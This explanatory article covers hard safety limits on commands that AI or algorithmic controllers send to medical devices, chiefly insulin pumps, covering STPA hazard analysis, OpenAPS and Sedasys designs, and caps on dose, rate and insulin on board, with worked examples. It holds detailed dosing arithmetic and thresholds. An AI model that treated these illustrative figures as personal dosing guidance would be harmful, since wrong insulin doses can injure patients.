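# Hard safety limits on AI-generated commands to medical devices

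## What a hard limit on a device command is

A hard limit is a bound on the dose, rate or setting that a medical device will apply. The software that computes the therapy cannot exceed it, and neither patient nor clinician can override it during therapy. These limits matter more now that some devices take doses and settings from trained models, which are programs that learn their behavior from data rather than from rules a person wrote. No one can list in advance everything such a model might compute, but a hard limit caps the result with a simple rule that holds even if the model malfunctions.

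Hard limits are most needed in closed-loop devices, which adjust therapy from sensor readings without a person approving each change. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes these devices as consisting of sensors, control algorithms and actuators, which are the parts that act on the patient, such as pumps, valves or stimulators. The agency's examples include anesthesia machines that adjust the anesthetic based on what the patient breathes out, ventilators that set oxygen based on blood oxygen saturation, infusion systems that respond to blood pressure, and devices that warm or cool the body. With any of them, too much or too little therapy can harm the patient, either quickly or over the whole period of use. The agency also lists automated insulin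 delivery, which has the most published evidence.

### Insulin and its delays

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissue take up glucose from the blood, so the person must take insulin for life. A pump supplies it in two ways. Basal insulin is a continuous background flow that covers the glucose the body releases between meals and overnight. A bolus is a single larger dose, given for a meal or to lower high blood glucose.

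The size of a correcting bolus depends on the correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin is expected to lower glucose, in mg/dL. Someone with a correction factor of 50, a glucose reading of 220 mg/dL and a target of 120 mg/dL needs to lower their glucose by 100 mg/dL, which takes 2 units. If 1.5 units from an earlier dose have yet to act, they need only another 0.5 units. Insulin that has yet to act is called insulin on board, and a device estimates it from past doses and an assumed duration of action. Medtronic's SmartGuard dosing algorithm, whose current form the FDA cleared in February 2026, lets the user set this duration from two to eight hours, according to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces.

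Delay makes dosing errors hard to correct. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built an insulin delivery system, *GlucOS*, and tried it with seven people. They report that injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, and nothing can remove it from the body in the meantime. Glucose sensor readings also lag behind blood glucose. A controller that recalculates every five minutes can therefore make 72 decisions before the insulin from its first one is fully absorbed. Even if no single command looks alarming, an excess of half a unit at each step adds up to 6 units in an hour, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL in a person with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit.

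Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which if severe and untreated can lead to loss of consciousness, seizure and, within hours, death. With too little insulin, the body burns fat for fuel and acids build up in the blood. This condition, called diabetic ketoacidosis, can kill within days. Stopping insulin is therefore safe only for a short time. Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose function, cleared together with SmartGuard, stops delivery when glucose reaches a preset low threshold or is predicted to reach it within 30 minutes, but resumes delivery after two hours at most. A limiter that blocked every doubtful dose and did nothing else would reduce the risk of an overdose but raise the risk of ketoacidosis.

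### The path of one command

Suppose the person above has a sensor reading of 220 mg/dL and 1.5 units of insulin on board. As Medtronic describes SmartGuard, the pump receives the reading over Bluetooth and passes it, along with anything the user has entered, to the controller, the software that computes commands. SmartGuard's controller runs inside the pump's firmware and has no screen or direct link to the sensor, so the pump handles all communication in both directions. Every five minutes the controller returns a command, which is the dose, rate or setting the device is to deliver.

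Simple arithmetic gave a dose of half a unit. A controller built on a trained model might instead wrongly predict a meal and command 4 units. Together with the insulin on board, that is enough to lower glucose by 275 mg/dL in someone who started at 220. The limiter is a deterministic component between the controller and the pump that checks each command and passes, reduces or refuses it. With a ceiling of 1 unit on automatic doses, it cuts the 4 units to 1, and the person ends up near 95 mg/dL, below target but out of danger.

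Real designs combine several such rules. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) places a safety layer between a controller and a simulated pump. The layer reduces any bolus that would push insulin on board above the patient's cap. It blocks boluses when glucose is near the hypoglycemic range and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. The controller cannot send commands directly to the pump.

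What remains of the command then goes to the actuator. The patient can still receive a different dose from the one commanded, for example because tubing blocks or a pump reaches the end of its range. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyze this hazard. The diabetes device simulator in *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the requested dose separately from the dose received and logs every rejected command with the reason. A limiter that counts insulin on board needs the delivered dose, since some of the requested insulin may never have entered the body. The next reading arrives five minutes later and mostly reflects earlier doses, and the cycle starts again.

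### Advice and closed-loop action

The same calculation can produce a recommendation instead of a command. A bolus calculator proposes a dose for a person to confirm, whereas a closed-loop system sends the command to the actuator without confirmation. One device may do both. SmartGuard adjusts basal insulin and gives correction boluses automatically, but for meal boluses the user enters the carbohydrates and starts the dose that the calculator has worked out. Nearly all marketed insulin systems are hybrids of this kind. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) names only one exception to carbohydrate counting, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, whose users still announce their meals in rough terms.

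It is unclear how much protection a person provides by confirming each dose. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in Chinese hospitals in which machine-learning software recommended insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Physicians adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. Their patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses were set by senior endocrinologists, so the physicians may well have been right to trust the software. But the trial offers little evidence on whether they would have caught a rare dangerous recommendation. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output without checking it.

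A closed-loop system must remove even this check, because a five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI accordingly ranks device functions by risk, from purely informational output up to fully autonomous action, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes it.

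### Hard limits and soft limits

A user can override a soft limit after seeing a warning, but can't override a hard limit. For example, an insulin pump might have a soft limit of 10 units and a hard limit of 25. If the wearer requests a 12-unit bolus for a large dinner, the pump shows a warning and delivers the dose once the wearer confirms. If the wearer enters 120 by mistake, the pump blocks the dose even if the wearer confirms it. Soft limits are suitable when the person has information that the device lacks, such as the size of the dinner, while hard limits are suitable for doses that no plausible circumstance would justify.

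This division of labor depends on someone being there to read the warning. Overnight, when no one is, the designer must have decided what happens if a prompt goes unanswered. If the pump delivers the dose anyway, the soft limit has no effect. If the pump withholds it, the soft limit acts as a hard one, possibly at a threshold the designer chose assuming a person could override it. Bounds on closed-loop commands therefore have to be hard, or at least have a defined outcome that requires no reply.

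Some existing safeguards fall between the two categories. Medtronic's low-glucose suspension stops automatic insulin delivery without asking the wearer, but the wearer can resume it at any time. Whether the wearer should be able to override the suspension depends on whether the wearer or the device is more likely to be wrong at that moment, and a person with severely low glucose may not be thinking clearly.

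### What "deterministic" buys

A deterministic limiter always gives the same decision for the same input, where the input includes any record the limiter keeps, such as past doses. Testers can therefore replay an incident and get the same result. If the rule is small enough, they can also test every possible input. For example, a limiter might take a requested dose and an estimate of insulin on board, each from 0 to 25 units in steps of 0.05, and a glucose reading from 40 to 400 mg/dL in whole numbers. These inputs have about 90 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can test them all. Nobody can test every input to a model that accepts free text. According to Mondaq, the FDA's paper treats testing every conceivable input to a generative AI device as impractical.

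A limiter needs to be small as well as deterministic, because determinism alone does not make software testable in this way. Conventional dosing code normally returns the same output for the same input, and a neural network with fixed weights can too. Venugopalan and colleagues counted 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and configuration parameters, and 90 branch statements in the core dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, and argued that this complexity makes its correctness hard to reason about. They formally verified their own 25-line version of the function, meaning they proved mathematically that the code meets its specification.

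Even a proven limiter can enforce the wrong limit. SmartGuard's users take between 8 and 250 units of insulin a day. A ceiling of 5 units per dose would be harmless, and perhaps too strict, for an adult at the top of that range, but it would let a child at the bottom receive more than half a day's insulin at once. The limiter would make this mistake every time, and exhaustive testing against its specification would find no fault. The same is true of a limiter that relies on a wrong correction factor or a false sensor reading. In one of the test scenarios used by Li and colleagues, a pump silently under-delivers while its sensor readings rise further and further above the true value. Any rule based on those readings will be consistently wrong.

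### What computes commands today

Marketed insulin systems mostly rely on conventional control algorithms. Galeano and colleagues sort them into three classes:

- Model predictive control, in CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ, uses a mathematical model to forecast glucose and picks the insulin rate that keeps the forecast closest to the target.
- Proportional-integral-derivative control, in the MiniMed 780G, works from the present distance to the target, the accumulated distance over time, and the speed at which glucose is changing.
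- Fuzzy logic, in the MD-Logic system, applies graded rules of the kind a clinician might state, such as giving somewhat more insulin when glucose is fairly high and rising.

Many current systems combine a predictive model with rule-based safety constraints. The line between these classes and AI is also less sharp than their names suggest. *From algorithm to alarm*, a review of insulin delivery, describes "black box" versions of model predictive control that learn insulin and glucose trends by pattern recognition. Rodrigues and colleagues count adaptive algorithms as AI, and even with that broad definition they found only seven randomized trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026.

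Neural networks have dosed real patients in a few small studies. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized crossover trial of a network that detects unannounced meals and doses insulin for them. The network detected 83.3% of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6% of its detections were false. A false detection could prompt insulin for food that no one had eaten, and a limiter has to contain that kind of command. A later system, AIDANET, replaced a model predictive controller with a compact network, and six adults used it for a week. In a retrospective comparison that Rodrigues and colleagues report, 99% of the network's small automatic boluses came within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the two did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. A one-week study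 of six people is too small to show how the network behaves in rare conditions.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a dosing policy by trial and error, is still largely limited to simulation. The experiments in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) used only virtual adults because insulin dosing can endanger real ones. Language models are at the same stage. Sarkar had them dose simulated patients, as did Li and colleagues.

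No medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. A spokesperson for the US health department told the outlet that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and no generative one. The larger figure covers AI of every kind, including software that never commands an actuator. The words "in a regulated way" matter too, since Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, has offered a generative feature with wellness recommendations since 2024 and maintains that it needed no premarket submission. That feature gives advice and does not command a pump. By early November the FDA had received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper and still planned to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

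## Deciding which commands the AI may issue

Before setting numerical limits, a designer has to decide which commands the controller may issue. An insulin pump may accept commands to give a bolus, change the basal rate, suspend delivery or alter stored settings, and the controller may need only some of these. A malfunctioning controller can't misuse a command that the device won't accept from it. To choose, the designer needs to know how each command could hurt the patient.

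### Finding the unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method of hazard analysis that suits this task because it examines commands as well as broken parts. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen:

- The controller does not give a command that the patient needs.
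- The controller gives a command that does harm, because the patient does not need it or because it is too large, too small or in the wrong direction.
- The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A command that lasts for some time stops too soon or continues too long.

For a drug dose, the analyst asks what happens if the device gives it when the patient does not need it, withholds it, gives too much or too little, gives it too early or too late, or continues it too long.

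The context of a command matters most in deciding whether it is unsafe. For example, giving a bolus is unsafe when glucose is low and falling, but not in itself. The handbook requires the context to be the patient's actual state, not the controller's estimate of it. If the controller gives a bolus because it wrongly predicted a meal, the analyst treats the wrong prediction as a cause and examines it in a later step. This separation is useful with a trained model because clinicians can list the states in which a given dose would do harm without knowing why the model might compute it.

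The analyst also assumes that existing safeguards may fail. A wearer might notice an overdose and eat something, but might also be asleep, so the overdose stays on the list.

Each unsafe command then becomes a constraint, such as "the controller must not give a bolus while glucose is low and falling". The threshold for "low" can be set later, and the handbook's own examples leave such values as "TBD". *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed et al., 2021) takes the same approach to insulin. It first defines the unsafe combinations of patient state and command, then fits the thresholds to data from simulated patients. It counts a command as unsafe if it leads to a hazard at any time while it can still affect the patient, which for insulin means looking hours ahead.

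Engineers can't decide alone which commands the AI may issue. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes an STPA of a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its treatment in real time. Four medical physicists led the analysis and worked with a team, mainly two more physicists and two radiation therapists, from the hospital department that used the machine.

### Working through insulin

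*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) names over- and under-dosing as the main hazards of automated insulin delivery. The table below applies the STPA questions to two commands: giving a bolus, and reducing or suspending basal insulin. Each cell gives a context and the harm that follows.

| How the command goes wrong | Bolus | Basal reduction or suspension |
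|---|---|---|
| Given when not needed | Glucose is in range and no food is coming: hypoglycemia | Glucose is already high: it rises further |
| Withheld | Glucose is climbing after a meal: prolonged high glucose | Glucose is low or falling fast: hypoglycemia |
| Too large | An earlier dose is still acting: hypoglycemia | The cut is deeper than the patient needs: high glucose |
| Too small | The meal was large: high glucose | The person is exercising: hypoglycemia |
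| Too early | The meal is delayed: hypoglycemia before the food arrives | Glucose is about to rise after a meal: a higher peak |
| Too late | The food has mostly entered the blood: high glucose, then hypoglycemia | Exercise has begun and earlier insulin is still acting: hypoglycemia |
| Continued too long | Does not apply to a single dose | The person goes for hours without insulin: ketoacidosis |

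A ceiling on dose size covers only part of this table. It limits the harm from an oversized or unnecessary bolus, but not from a dose that comes late or not at all. Timing is especially hard with insulin, whose effect does not peak until about 90 minutes after delivery, according to Blauw and colleagues. Even a sensor that detected exercise immediately would be too late to prevent all the harm. Two studies they cite, one in adolescents and one in virtual patients, concluded that users need to announce exercise well before it starts.

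The "does not apply" cell can mislead because, although a single bolus has no duration, a controller can send the same bolus again. Under STPA, the repeat would count as a command given when not needed, because the first dose is still acting. An analyst who considers only one bolus at a time will miss it.

### The same questions for other therapies

The next table covers five other commands more briefly. The times in the last column are order-of-magnitude estimates based on general physiology. A manufacturer would have to establish its own figures for its intended patients.

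| Command | Harm from too much | Harm from too little | How long therapy can safely stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor rate (a drug that raises blood pressure) | Very high blood pressure, strain on the heart, poor blood flow to the limbs and gut | Low blood pressure, organ damage | A few minutes at most in a dependent patient |
| Propofol rate (a sedative) | Breathing slows or stops, blood pressure falls | The patient wakes, moves or feels pain | Indefinitely if the procedure can pause; minutes if it can't |
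| Inspired oxygen | Lung injury; eye damage in premature infants | Damage to the brain and heart | Seconds to minutes in a patient who needs added oxygen |
| Ventilator breath size | Overstretched lungs, lower blood pressure | Carbon dioxide builds up, oxygen falls | About a minute if the patient can't breathe unaided |
| Neurostimulator strength (for Parkinson's disease) | Involuntary movements, slurred speech | Tremor and stiffness return | Often hours, though symptoms may return within minutes |

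The safe direction for changing a dose depends on the therapy. A controller that can only reduce propofol is unlikely to kill anyone, but one that can only reduce a vasopressor could.

Commands also affect one another. The FDA's closed-loop guidance gives the example of a device that controls both blood pressure and depth of anesthesia. Because anesthetics lower blood pressure, a command that is safe for one loop can create a hazard in the other. The FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether the automation chooses therapeutic targets, such as the blood pressure to aim for. Changing a target is also a command, and an analyst who looks only at doses could overlook it.

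### Removing a command: OpenAPS and the bolus

The simplest restriction is to leave out a command. The open-source insulin system OpenAPS did this in its original algorithm, oref0, which can't issue boluses. According to its design document, pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally have no effective limit on how often one is given. Software stuck in a loop could therefore deliver a lethal amount of insulin in doses that are each within the pump's limit. If a pump allowed boluses of 5 units, a faulty controller that sent one every five minutes would deliver 60 units in an hour.

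Instead, oref0 sets temporary basal rates, which replace the scheduled basal rate for a limited time. Sending the same rate again extends that time slightly rather than adding a second dose on top of the first. A temporary rate of 3 units an hour, sent twelve times in an hour, still delivers about 3 units. The pump also ignores any rate above its configured maximum, and OpenAPS sets its own cap, often lower, so that the wearer can offset even the worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. To do this, the wearer must be awake and notice the problem.

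OpenAPS uses no machine learning, but the ban would work the same way with a trained model because it does not depend on how the controller arrives at a dose. The designer has to enforce the ban outside the model, because instructing the model not to give boluses would leave the command available. If a model can output any text or number, the software between it and the pump should be able to turn that output into a temporary basal rate and nothing else.

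Under the ban, people who use oref0 still have to give their own mealtime boluses, because a temporary basal rate delivers insulin too slowly to cover a meal. After a bolus, oref0 generally does not change the basal rate until glucose behaves unexpectedly, so it doesn't counteract the dose the user has just chosen.

### Commands that expire

Temporary basal rates also expire, after 30 minutes in oref0. Suppose someone's scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour, and the controller raises it to 3 and then loses contact with the pump. Over the next half hour the pump delivers 1.5 units instead of 0.5, then returns to the schedule. The excess is 1 unit, enough to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL in a person with a correction factor of 50. If the controller had changed the stored basal rate instead, the excess would reach 16 units over an eight-hour night.

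Expiry also protects against too little insulin. When oref0 stops insulin because glucose is low, it sets a zero rate for 30 minutes and renews it as long as glucose is not rising. If the connection fails, the zero rate expires and basal insulin resumes, so the wearer does not go all night without any. OpenAPS's general rule is that it should be safe for each temporary rate to run to its end and the normal schedule to resume, even if neither the system nor the wearer does anything more.

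Blauw and colleagues propose that a person should be able to stop automatic control safely for at least 15 minutes, for example to replace a sensor. Expiring commands also make this requirement easier to meet.

A device can return to a safe setting when the controller stops renewing its commands, but this doesn't protect against a controller that keeps renewing a bad command, so the device still needs a cap on the rate. There must also be a safe setting to return to. Most people who use an insulin pump have a basal schedule that has worked for them before. A patient in shock may have no such setting, because the vasopressor rate that suited them an hour ago could now be far too low.

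### Authority in one direction

A designer can also let the controller reduce therapy but not increase it. Blauw and colleagues describe a progression in automated insulin delivery from systems that only reduce or suspend insulin when glucose is low, to systems that also increase it when glucose is high, to systems that continuously steer glucose toward a target.

OpenAPS starts its users near the beginning of this progression. Its limit on extra insulin on board from high temporary rates defaults to zero. Until the user raises the limit, the system mostly cuts insulin to prevent low glucose. It can exceed the scheduled rate only to make up for insulin it withheld earlier, once glucose starts to recover.

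Allowing the AI only to reduce insulin limits the harm a sensor error can cause. Blauw and colleagues note that lying on a glucose sensor can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes, mostly at night. A reduce-only system might then needlessly withhold basal insulin for about half an hour, which does little harm. If the sensor reads too high, the system fails to cut insulin when it should, but it doesn't add any. A system that can increase insulin might respond to the same reading with an overdose.

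A smaller set of commands is not always safer. Insulin can only lower glucose, so an insulin-only system can't reverse an overdose. Some experimental systems add a second pump with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Blauw and colleagues consider this a potentially important safety measure, but the second pump adds hazards, such as loading a cartridge into the wrong pump or delivering both hormones at once.

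### Staying near a clinician's setting

Many devices already use automatic control without making treatment decisions. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes a ventilator that holds inspired oxygen at the value a clinician has set from a device that regulates one of the patient's physiological variables, such as blood oxygen. An intermediate design could let the controller choose the setting, but only within a band around the clinician's value.

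A nurse might set a vasopressor at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and let the controller move it between 0.08 and 0.12. If the patient needs more than 0.12, the controller has to alert the nurse. This limits the dose and makes the automation less likely to mask the patient's decline. The FDA warns that a closed-loop device can keep a vital sign stable by steadily changing the therapy, so the alarm that would have revealed the decline never sounds.

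However, this approach carries over any error in the starting value. OpenAPS works from the basal rates and correction factor the wearer already uses. If the scheduled basal rate is too high, the system goes back to delivering too much insulin each time a temporary rate expires.

### Asking before a large step

Requiring confirmation lets the controller propose a large change but not make it alone. The person confirming is a second decision-maker, whom STPA analyzes in the same way as software. A nurse can approve a harmful increase, reject a necessary one or answer too late. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, which applies STPA to diagnostic software, lists automation bias as a possible cause of such errors. The FDA also says that people who mostly watch a device may monitor it less carefully and gradually lose the skill to take over.

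Like a soft limit, confirmation works best when the person knows something the controller doesn't. The change must also be able to wait. A meal bolus often meets both conditions, but a vasopressor increase during a sudden fall in blood pressure may meet neither. People who see frequent prompts also learn to approve them without reading, which is a reason to reserve confirmation for large, rare steps.

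### What later versions of OpenAPS relaxed

OpenAPS later lifted its ban on boluses, under certain conditions. An intermediate feature, Advanced Meal Assist, improved dosing after meals but still required users to count carbohydrates and give a mealtime bolus. The developers wanted to respond to meals sooner, because insulin acts slowly, and to reduce the work for users. Their next algorithm, oref1, can give small doses called supermicroboluses.

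These doses mostly bring forward insulin that the pump would have delivered later. Before giving one, oref1 sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back into range even if the person absorbs no more food. If the basal rate is 1 unit an hour, half an hour at zero withholds as much insulin as a half-unit microbolus adds. If the controller then loses contact with the pump, the zero rate is already running, so the pump at first delivers less insulin.

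The repetition problem that justified the original ban needed separate safeguards. Before each dose, oref1 reads the pump's reservoir level and treatment history, calculates the dose, then rechecks the reservoir and confirms that no bolus is in progress. This is meant to catch a dose that has already gone in, or one that another controller is giving through the same pump. Each microbolus is also at most a third of the insulin the person currently needs, so if two controllers dose at almost the same moment, the person still receives no more than two-thirds of that amount. oref1 gives microboluses only while the body is still absorbing carbohydrates. A few hours after a meal, the system returns to oref0's behavior, which it usually follows through the night.

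The developers report that oref1 has proven at least as safe as its predecessor in terms of low glucose, but their design document gives no figures for this. oref1 is safe only if its record of delivered insulin is correct, whereas the ban in oref0 holds even if the software has no record of earlier doses. The developers recommend that new users stay with oref0 until they have satisfied themselves that it is safe.

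### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon Endo-Surgery, combined several of these restrictions. It gave propofol to relatively healthy adults during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician entered the infusion rate. The system calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes, and then continued at the entered rate.

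From then on, the software could reduce the sedative, propofol, by itself. If oxygen saturation or breathing began to worsen, it suspended the infusion and restarted it at a lower rate once the warning cleared. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell too far, it stopped the infusion until a clinician restarted it. The FDA's summary describes no automatic increase above the clinician's rate. By contrast, the software could raise the oxygen flow by itself, from 2 to 8 liters a minute when saturation fell below 96%, and to 12 liters at 88% or less. It would not deliver propofol unless oxygen was available.

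Ethicon also limited which problems triggered an automatic response. When blood pressure was low, for example, the system alerted the clinician and left the infusion unchanged until they decided what to do, because the cause might be a fainting reflex and cutting the drug might be the wrong treatment.

Even this limited automation met resistance. An FDA advisory panel supported approval in 2009, provided the labeling required a three-person team, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. The agency still rejected the application in 2010, after anesthesiologist groups raised safety concerns, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. It approved the system in May 2013.

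Sedasys restricted the clinician as well. After one rate increase, the clinician had to wait three minutes before the next, and the size of an increase depended on how well the patient responded to a prompt to squeeze a handset. A separate button gave an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram for brief discomfort, followed by a 90-second lockout. The lockout limited how often doses could be given, a limit OpenAPS's developers found missing from insulin pumps, but it did not limit the total dose. A clinician who pressed the button every 90 seconds would give about 167 micrograms per kilogram per minute, more than twice the system's maximum initial infusion rate of 75.

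## Setting the limits on dose, rate and drug still active

Most single limits leave a gap, as the lockout on Sedasys did, so a device usually needs several. The FDA's closed-loop guidance suggests that manufacturers consider four constraints on what a device delivers, though not all of them suit every device:

- upper and lower limits on the therapy
- the total delivered over time, including therapy to which the body has not yet responded
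- how fast delivery can change
- how much overshoot and undershoot to allow

### What each constraint catches

An upper limit on each command prevents a single excessive dose, but it does not prevent repeated doses that are each within the limit. OpenAPS initially banned boluses because of this risk.

A lower limit matters when too little therapy does harm. The FDA's example is a device that delivers oxygen with anesthetic gas and should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, roughly its share in air. With insulin, the danger comes from many commands in a row to deliver none, so a useful lower limit applies over a period of time, like Medtronic's two-hour maximum on automatic suspension.

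A limit on the total dose blocks doses that are acceptable individually but not together. It has to count drug that has not yet acted, because the patient's readings don't yet reflect it. This limit alone still lets the controller give the whole allowance at once. If the allowance is 3 units and a sensor briefly reads far too high, the controller can give all 3 units before a correct reading arrives.

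A limit on how quickly the infusion rate can change prevents large, rapid swings. Suppose a controller switches a vasopressor between 0.05 and 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute every minute. Both rates may be within bounds, and the total dose is the same as at a steady 0.10, but the patient's blood pressure could rise and fall with each switch. Limiting the change to 0.01 each minute would prevent this, although the rate could still rise by 0.10 in ten minutes.

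The right step size depends on how often the controller acts. A 20% increase may be reasonable once an hour, but a controller that makes one every five minutes raises the rate almost ninefold in an hour. The FDA similarly warns that a device may apply a dosing rule every few minutes when the clinical study it came from applied it hourly. The limit can also differ for increases and decreases. An insulin controller should be able to cut delivery to zero in one step, even if it can increase delivery only gradually.

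Overshoot and undershoot describe how far the patient's response goes past the target. Monitoring them can reveal problems that dose limits miss, such as a patient who is more sensitive to the drug than the settings assume. But a limiter controls only the dose, so it has to convert the allowed overshoot or undershoot into an amount of drug. If a device aims for a glucose of 110 mg/dL and the designer accepts a dip to 80, someone with a correction factor of 50 can receive at most 0.6 units more than the dose that would reach the target. This conversion relies on a prediction of the patient's response, and shields use a more detailed one.

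### Calculating insulin on board

To estimate insulin on board, Hu and Li (2015), in *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, use a model with two compartments. Insulin enters the first compartment at the delivery rate u, moves to the second, and then drops out of the estimate. A constant k sets the speed of both steps:

```
dC1/dt = u − k × C1
dC2/dt = k × (C1 − C2)
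insulin on board = C1 + C2
```

For a single bolus of B units given t minutes ago, the equations give the insulin remaining as B × (1 + kt) × e^(−kt). Hu and Li list a value of k for each duration of insulin action from two to eight hours. The table shows how much of a bolus remains, calculated with three of their values.

| Duration setting | k (per minute) | After 1 h | After 2 h | After 3 h | After 4 h | After 6 h |
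|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.039 | 32% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 0.0195 | 67% | 32% | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 hours | 0.013 | 82% | 54% | 32% | 18% | 5% |

The estimate of active insulin depends heavily on the duration setting. Suppose someone took 3.7 units two hours ago. With a four-hour setting, the limiter counts 1.2 units as still active. With a two-hour setting, it counts only 0.2, so it allows one unit more. If the insulin actually lasts four hours, that extra unit could lower glucose by 50 mg/dL more than intended. Hu and Li point out that setting the duration too long leads to doses that are too small and to high glucose.

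A designer can put a hard limit on this setting too. AndroidAPS, an open-source phone app that runs OpenAPS's algorithms, accepts no duration shorter than five hours, according to its manual page *OpenAPS features*.

Systems also differ in which insulin they count as on board. OpenAPS counts basal insulin only where it differs from the scheduled rate, so a person on their usual basal rate, with no recent bolus, has no insulin on board. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) counts all basal insulin. In its model, a steady basal rate of 1 unit an hour keeps about 2.6 units on board. A limit of 3 units would leave this person 3 units of room in OpenAPS but only 0.4 in the other system. A designer who copies a limit from one system to another also has to copy the way the first system counts insulin.

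Any estimate of the insulin still active will be wrong if some insulin goes unrecorded. Someone whose pump stops working may inject insulin with a pen and then reconnect the pump. The FDA recommends that a device ask the user about any therapy given in the meantime before it resumes automatic control, so that its safety constraints still hold.

### One patient, two limits

Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, combine a limit on insulin on board with a cap on the delivery rate. Under their rule, the permitted insulin on board is the amount that would bring glucose down to the target:

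permitted insulin on board = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

During the day, they also cap delivery at four times the scheduled basal rate. Both limits are easy to apply to a person with a glucose reading of 260 mg/dL, a target of 110, a correction factor of 50, a basal rate of 1.0 unit an hour and 1.2 units on board, not counting scheduled basal insulin:

1. The permitted insulin on board is (260 − 110) ÷ 50, or 3.0 units.
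2. The person already has 1.2 units, which leaves room for 1.8.
3. Four times the basal rate is 4 units an hour, or 0.33 units per five-minute cycle.
4. The lower of the two limits applies, so if the controller requests 5 units, the limiter cuts the request to 0.33.

Without a limit, the 5 units of insulin and the 1.2 units still active would be enough to lower glucose by 310 mg/dL in someone who started at 260 mg/dL.

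Basal insulin would have supplied 0.08 of the 0.33 units anyway, so each cycle at the cap uses up 0.25 units of room. If the controller's commands stay above the cap, the 1.8 units of room run out in about 36 minutes. This estimate ignores the decay of insulin already on board, which frees up room, and assumes that glucose stays constant. If the reading falls to 210, for instance, the permitted amount drops from 3.0 units to 2.0.

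This person needs both limits. The rate cap stops the controller from giving the whole 1.8 units based on one reading. Without the limit on insulin on board, the controller could still add 0.25 units every cycle for two hours, a total of 6 units, which could lower glucose by 300 mg/dL.

When active insulin reaches the limit, the rule still allows the scheduled basal rate, so the limiter can block extra insulin for hours without raising the risk of ketoacidosis.

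Ozaslan and colleagues build both limits into the optimization that computes each dose. A neural network that outputs a dose directly has no optimization step, so a separate limiter has to apply the same arithmetic to its output.

### Where the numbers come from

Drug labeling is the most direct source for these limits. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how a device keeps to the labeling of the drug it delivers, including the maximum rate and the cumulative amount over time. Labeling is less useful for insulin because people's needs differ so widely that prescribers have to tailor the dose.

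Population data can fill some of the gap. The FDA recommends working out how much patients vary under normal and worst-case conditions, for example from the clinical literature. However, a limit for a whole population has to allow for the patients who need the most, so it is too loose for everyone else. AndroidAPS has fixed ceilings on the basal rate for each type of patient: 2 units an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for an adult, 12 for an insulin-resistant adult and 25 in pregnancy. The person in the example, whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour, could receive ten times that rate under the adult ceiling. In one hour they would get 9 units more than usual, enough to lower glucose by 450 mg/dL.

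A limit based on the patient's own settings fits more closely. OpenAPS caps a temporary basal rate at the lowest of three values:

- the maximum set on the pump
- three times the highest basal rate in the day's schedule
- four times the basal rate scheduled for that moment

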